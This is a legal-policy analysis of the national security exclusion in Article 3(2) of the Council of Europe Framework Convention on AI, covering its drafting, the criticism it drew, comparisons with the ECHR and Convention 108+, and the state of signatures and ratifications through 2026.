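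The Assembly adopted both amendments on 18 April in Opinion 303, by 66 votes to 0 with no abstentions according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* (2024). The opinion includes two paragraphs of regret about private companies but does not explain the national security amendment, which is explained only in the rapporteur's report. The headline of Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour* mentioned only the "public-private imbalance".

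Neither amendment made it into the adopted text. Article 3(4) in the March draft, which the Council of Europe published with the request for an opinion, is identical to the adopted version. The only change to Article 3(2) between March and May was the deletion of one "the".

### The case for the compromise

Supporters of the final text mostly defended the treaty as a whole. They wanted a global instrument, and states with different legal systems would join only if it gave them flexibility. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain, several other EU members and the Commission preferred broad participation to an ambitious text with few Parties. The CAI's Chair, Thomas Schneider, wanted binding but flexible rules. At the adoption, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, presented the treaty as a standard supported by states on different continents.

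Even critics accepted much of this. The Assembly welcomed the treaty's potential global reach, and Global Partners Digital (2024), which had opposed blanket exemptions, called the draft a milestone and a significant step forward. A modest treaty that includes the United States could well do more good than a strict one limited to Europe.

This argument explains the compromise on companies better than the one on national security. The United States had made clear that it could not accept binding rules for its private sector. But if Hoxtell's interviewees are right about the American position on national security, the exclusion was needed mainly to secure the participation of European states rather than the United States. Other non-European governments may also have wanted it, but their positions remain secret.

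Supporters could also hope to improve the treaty later. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for stronger rules on national security, said that the future Conference of the Parties could and should play a crucial role in developing the Convention. The Conference can make recommendations and propose amendments. But under Article 28, an amendment enters into force only after every Party has accepted it, so one Party that relies on the exclusion could block its removal.

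### Adoption, first verdicts and signature

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024. On 6 June, ECNL called the treaty an "(empty) eggshell" in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024) and complained that states had "blatantly ignored" all calls for human rights protection without blanket exemptions. It listed national security first among the treaty's flaws, ahead of the missing principle on health and the environment and the imprecise language of the duties. On 10 July, EDRi published a milder version without the quoted phrases, *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024).

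"Empty" fairly describes what the Convention requires of a security service whose government uses the exclusion, although it is too harsh for the rest of the public sector, where the duties are vague but binding. ECNL itself promised to monitor how states implemented the treaty and to press them to do so as strongly as possible.

When the Convention opened for signature on 5 September, the first signatories were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. By then, SecurityWeek had mentioned the exclusion in the subtitle of its article *The AI Convention*, "Lofty Goals, Legal Loopholes, and National Security Caveats".

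## How the clause has been read and applied since September 2024

No government has used Article 3(2) yet, because the Convention is not in force. The debate since September 2024 has been about what the clause would permit, and most of the evidence comes from other laws. The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. States' most dangerous uses of AI are in national security and defence.
2. A Party need not meet the Convention's duties there.
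3. Those duties would give people protection that existing law does not.
4. Therefore the Convention protects people least where they need it most.

Critics usually leave the third step unstated, but nearly all the replies target it.

### The most dangerous uses

Hoxtell concludes that the exclusion leaves a gap where AI affects rights the most. A welfare office that relies on a faulty AI system may wrongly stop someone's payments, but an army that does so may kill the wrong person, and a security service may watch someone for years without their knowledge, leaving them no chance to point out the mistake.

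*When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) reports that a 2015 French law gave the state broad powers to run algorithms over large sets of metadata, such as records of who contacted whom, to look for possible terrorists. The authorities later extended the method to websites, messaging apps and web searches, and a 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference, which the French parliament's intelligence committee called an "omnipresent and lasting threat". Prabu and Wisniak, both of ECNL, object that the scope and safeguards remain opaque. They do not say how many people the algorithms have wrongly flagged, and an outsider would struggle to find out. France has not signed the Convention, although the EU has ratified it.

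The French case is evidence that governments use powerful AI on large populations for security purposes, but not that this use has harmed anyone in particular. The claim about severity is easier to defend for weapons. But Article 3(4) would keep weapons out of the Convention even if states deleted Article 3(2), so the argument against the national security clause has to rest mainly on intelligence work.

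### The freedom not to use the exclusion

Defenders of the clause can point out that it is optional. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (November 2024), Babická and Giacomin urge governments to rely on it only when they can still guarantee that their AI activities respect human rights.

This is good advice, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A government that says nothing keeps the exclusion, and nobody outside the government can tell whether its security service follows the Convention voluntarily. Norway, for example, has declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. Once bound, it would have to apply those chapters to a supermarket chain's use of AI, but not to the Norwegian intelligence service's.

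### Does human rights law already do the job?

Babická and Giacomin, of the International Commission of Jurists, call Article 3(2) a blanket exemption and contrast it with the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which weighs security against rights case by case. They warn that, despite the proviso, governments may cite national security to avoid their human rights obligations.

The two treaties do differ, but they do not conflict, because the exclusion does not change the ECHR. Babická and Giacomin also concede that the court has been inconsistent about national security, sometimes giving governments wide discretion and sometimes much less. The ECHR is therefore a less reliable standard than their contrast suggests.

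Rotenberg (2025), who founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy and took part in drafting the treaty, reads the proviso more optimistically. In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, he writes that Parties "will be obliged to ensure" that their security activities respect international law. He gives no argument for this reading, and even if he is right, the proviso adds little to the law that already binds a Party.

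Defenders can also reply that the Convention creates no new human rights, so the exclusion takes none away. But according to paragraph 13 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, Chapters II to VI contain binding obligations meant to make existing rights work in practice. It is hard to see why those obligations would be needed for a job centre but not for an intelligence service.

Critics of the exclusion may overestimate what it removes, because it is unclear how much protection the Convention's duties provide. Stoyanova recalls that the 2020 feasibility study found existing rights too general to settle how they apply to AI. She doubts that the Convention fixes this, because Article 4 mostly refers back to the same rights. She also notes that the Convention's remedies and safeguards apply only when a system "significantly" affects human rights, whereas human rights law requires a remedy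 for minor interferences too.

### Facial recognition at a protest

Suppose a domestic intelligence service runs facial recognition on footage of a peaceful protest to find out who was there. It suspects that a foreign government is paying the organisers.

If the Convention applied in full, the service would have to assess in advance how the system might affect privacy and freedom of assembly, and record the assessment. Its government would have to consider whether to ban this use. The service would also have to document the system for authorised bodies, and an independent overseer could check all of this. The protesters might still learn nothing, because the duty to notify covers people "interacting" with an AI system, which hardly describes someone walking past a camera. Stoyanova points out that the Explanatory Report also allows security exceptions to the transparency duties.

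| | Full Convention | Article 3(2) | ECHR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and proportionality | Yes, through existing human rights law | Only through other law | Yes |
| Written risk assessment | Yes | No | No general duty |
| Documentation of the system | Yes, for authorised bodies | No | No general duty, but missing safeguards count against the government |
| Notice to the protesters | Only where appropriate | No | Not always |
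| Independent oversight | Yes | No | Yes, for secret surveillance |
| International court for individuals | No | No | Yes, in Strasbourg |

Two Strasbourg judgments show what the ECHR can do where the AI Convention does not apply. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber considered the bulk interception of communications by British intelligence. It accepted that states may intercept in bulk for national security, but required independent authorisation at the outset, checks on necessity and proportionality at each stage, supervision, and independent review afterwards. The British system failed, partly because a minister rather than an independent body had authorised the interception. The court did not require the government to notify the people it had spied on, as long as anyone who suspected interception could complain to an independent body.

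This is a strong reply to the critics, since the court imposed on an intelligence service some of the same kinds of safeguards that the Convention would have required. But the applicants went to court only after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programmes in 2013, and the final judgment came eight years later.

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is closer to the protest example. Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures online, apparently used facial recognition to identify and locate him, and charged him with failing to give notice of a demonstration. The court found violations of his rights to private life and freedom of expression. It called facial recognition highly intrusive and said its use required detailed rules and strong safeguards.

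Glukhin had trouble proving that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The court accepted his account because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly. A duty to document the system would have made his case easier. He did know that the police had identified him, because they arrested him. If an intelligence service only adds a protester's name to a file, the protester would not know to complain. *Glukhin* also concerned a trivial offence, and the court might well give a government more latitude when it can show a real threat from abroad.

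For a protester in Europe, Article 3(2) mainly removes the checks that come before surveillance. The ECHR requires some safeguards in advance, but the court can usually enforce them only after an individual brings a case.

The Convention may still affect the court's judgments. Stoyanova argues that its principles can guide the development of human rights law, since the court often draws on other treaties when it interprets the ECHR. She does not apply this to security services, but the court could, for example, treat a written risk assessment as a normal safeguard and ask why an intelligence service had none. The government would answer that states deliberately left national security out of the Convention, which might persuade the court but would not bind it.

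If the police use the same system to look for a shoplifter, the full Convention applies to that use. They have to assess the risks and document the system, and their overseer can ask about its error rate. Some of this would indirectly benefit the protesters, because a test showing that the software is unreliable for dark-skinned faces is relevant to both the police and the intelligence service. These measures would not reveal whom the intelligence service was looking for or what it did with the matches.

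### Parties outside the ECHR

Five signatories are outside the Council of Europe and the ECHR: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. All five have joined the UN covenant on civil and political rights, so the proviso refers to some obligations that bind them. Canada and Uruguay, but not the other three, also let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant but cannot issue binding judgments. Uruguay has also accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding.

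The proviso is weakest for surveillance abroad. The United States has long held that the covenant protects only people on its own territory. On that view, if an American agency used facial recognition on a protest in another country, the covenant would not be "applicable" to the people it identified, and the proviso would add little protection. If the full Convention applied, the agency would at least have to assess the risks.

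Rotenberg quotes the US State Department's view that the Convention sets a baseline in international law for how governments use AI. This is a fair description for most American agencies, but Article 3(2) would exempt those that do intelligence work.

### Who decides what counts as national security?

Each Party initially makes this decision itself, and governments have stretched the term "national security". Prabu and Wisniak describe a Spanish system called BOSCO, which decides who gets vouchers to help with electricity bills. The civil society group Civio asked for its source code in 2018, and the government refused, citing national security. In 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court rejected that argument and ordered the government to provide access. Serbia also cited national security when its equality commissioner asked to see an algorithm used in social services.

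Neither government was relying on Article 3(2), and neither system would fall under it on any sensible reading. But the cases show that a government may cite national security to keep ordinary software secret. In Spain, a court corrected this, but that required an organisation to sue and took seven years.

The EU's Court of Justice has set some limits, linking national security to the essential functions of the state and to activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. When governments wanted telecom companies to retain everyone's data, the court required a threat that was genuine and either present or foreseeable. Under this test, a vague suspicion of foreign money would not be enough in the protest example. However, these rulings concern electronic communications, and Prabu and Wisniak regard it as an open question whether they extend to AI. The rulings also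 don't bind countries outside the EU, and no court is responsible for giving "national security interests" a common meaning for all Parties to the Convention.

### The data protection treaty's alternative

Convention 108+, the data protection treaty that Ævarsdóttir cited against the exclusion, does not exclude national security from its scope, so it covers intelligence services and armed forces. Its Article 11 lets a state make exceptions for national security only by law, and only where they are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A state may limit only the provisions the article lists, such as people's right to know what data it holds about them and some powers of the data protection authority. It must still have independent and effective review of national security work.

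The list does not include the duty to examine the likely impact of data processing before it starts. In the protest example, the intelligence service could keep the facial recognition secret from the protesters but would still have to consider beforehand how it might affect them. Critics wanted something close to this from the AI treaty. Convention 108+ also provides for authorities that can issue decisions and impose sanctions, as Stoyanova notes, whereas the AI treaty largely lets each Party decide the role of its overseers.

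The comparison is weakened by the status of Convention 108+, which needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and was still short of them in early 2025, more than six years after it opened for signature. The original Convention 108 of 1981, which is in force, let a state exclude whole categories of data files by declaration. Still, when Convention 108+ was written, its drafters deliberately removed that option, whereas the AI treaty lets states exclude national security activities without requiring a declaration.

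### Signatures, ratifications and the EU

By September 2026 the Convention had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Fifteen are Council of Europe members, five are the non-European states above, and one is the EU. The most recent signatory on Overheid.nl's list is Albania, which signed in June 2026.

Only the EU has ratified the Convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 in Chișinău, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as reported in European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late October the Convention needed four more ratifications, so with the three-month waiting period it could not enter into force before February 2027. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration.

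Overheid.nl also lists three formal declarations, from the EU, Norway and Ukraine. All three explain how the signatory will deal with private companies, and the EU and Ukraine add statements about territory. None mentions Article 3(2). The Convention does not require signatories to declare whether they will use the exclusion, so this omission isn't evidence that the three intend to use it.

The EU's ratification changes very little for intelligence services. Under its 2024 decision to sign, the EU will implement the Convention only through the AI Act and other EU law. Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same facial recognition system to the police and to an intelligence service, the company has to meet the Act's requirements for the product,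 but the Act does not cover the intelligence service's use of it.

None of the 27 EU member states has signed the Convention separately. EU law partly covers the French algorithms. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice set conditions for the automated metadata analysis that France required telecom companies to carry out. But the EU implements the Convention mainly through the AI Act, which excludes national security. Without Article 3(2), the member states would therefore probably have had to ratify alongside the EU to cover their security services fully. The exclusion spared them that, which may be part of why the EU insisted on it.

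Prabu and Wisniak report that Hungary's government outlawed Pride events and used facial recognition against protesters, which they think may violate the AI Act's ban on certain biometric systems. ECNL and two other groups have asked the European Commission to take action. As of February 2026, Hungary had not invoked national security. If it did, the dispute would be about whether the Act applies at all, rather than whether it permits the cameras. The ECHR would apply either way, and after *Glukhin* the government would have a difficult case to defend.

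Switzerland may be among the first states to decide whether to apply the Convention to national security activities, a choice Article 3(2) leaves open. It signed in March 2025, is outside the EU, and discussed implementation and ratification at a conference in Zurich in September 2026. The treaty would allow its legislators to require the Swiss intelligence service to carry out the Convention's risk assessments.
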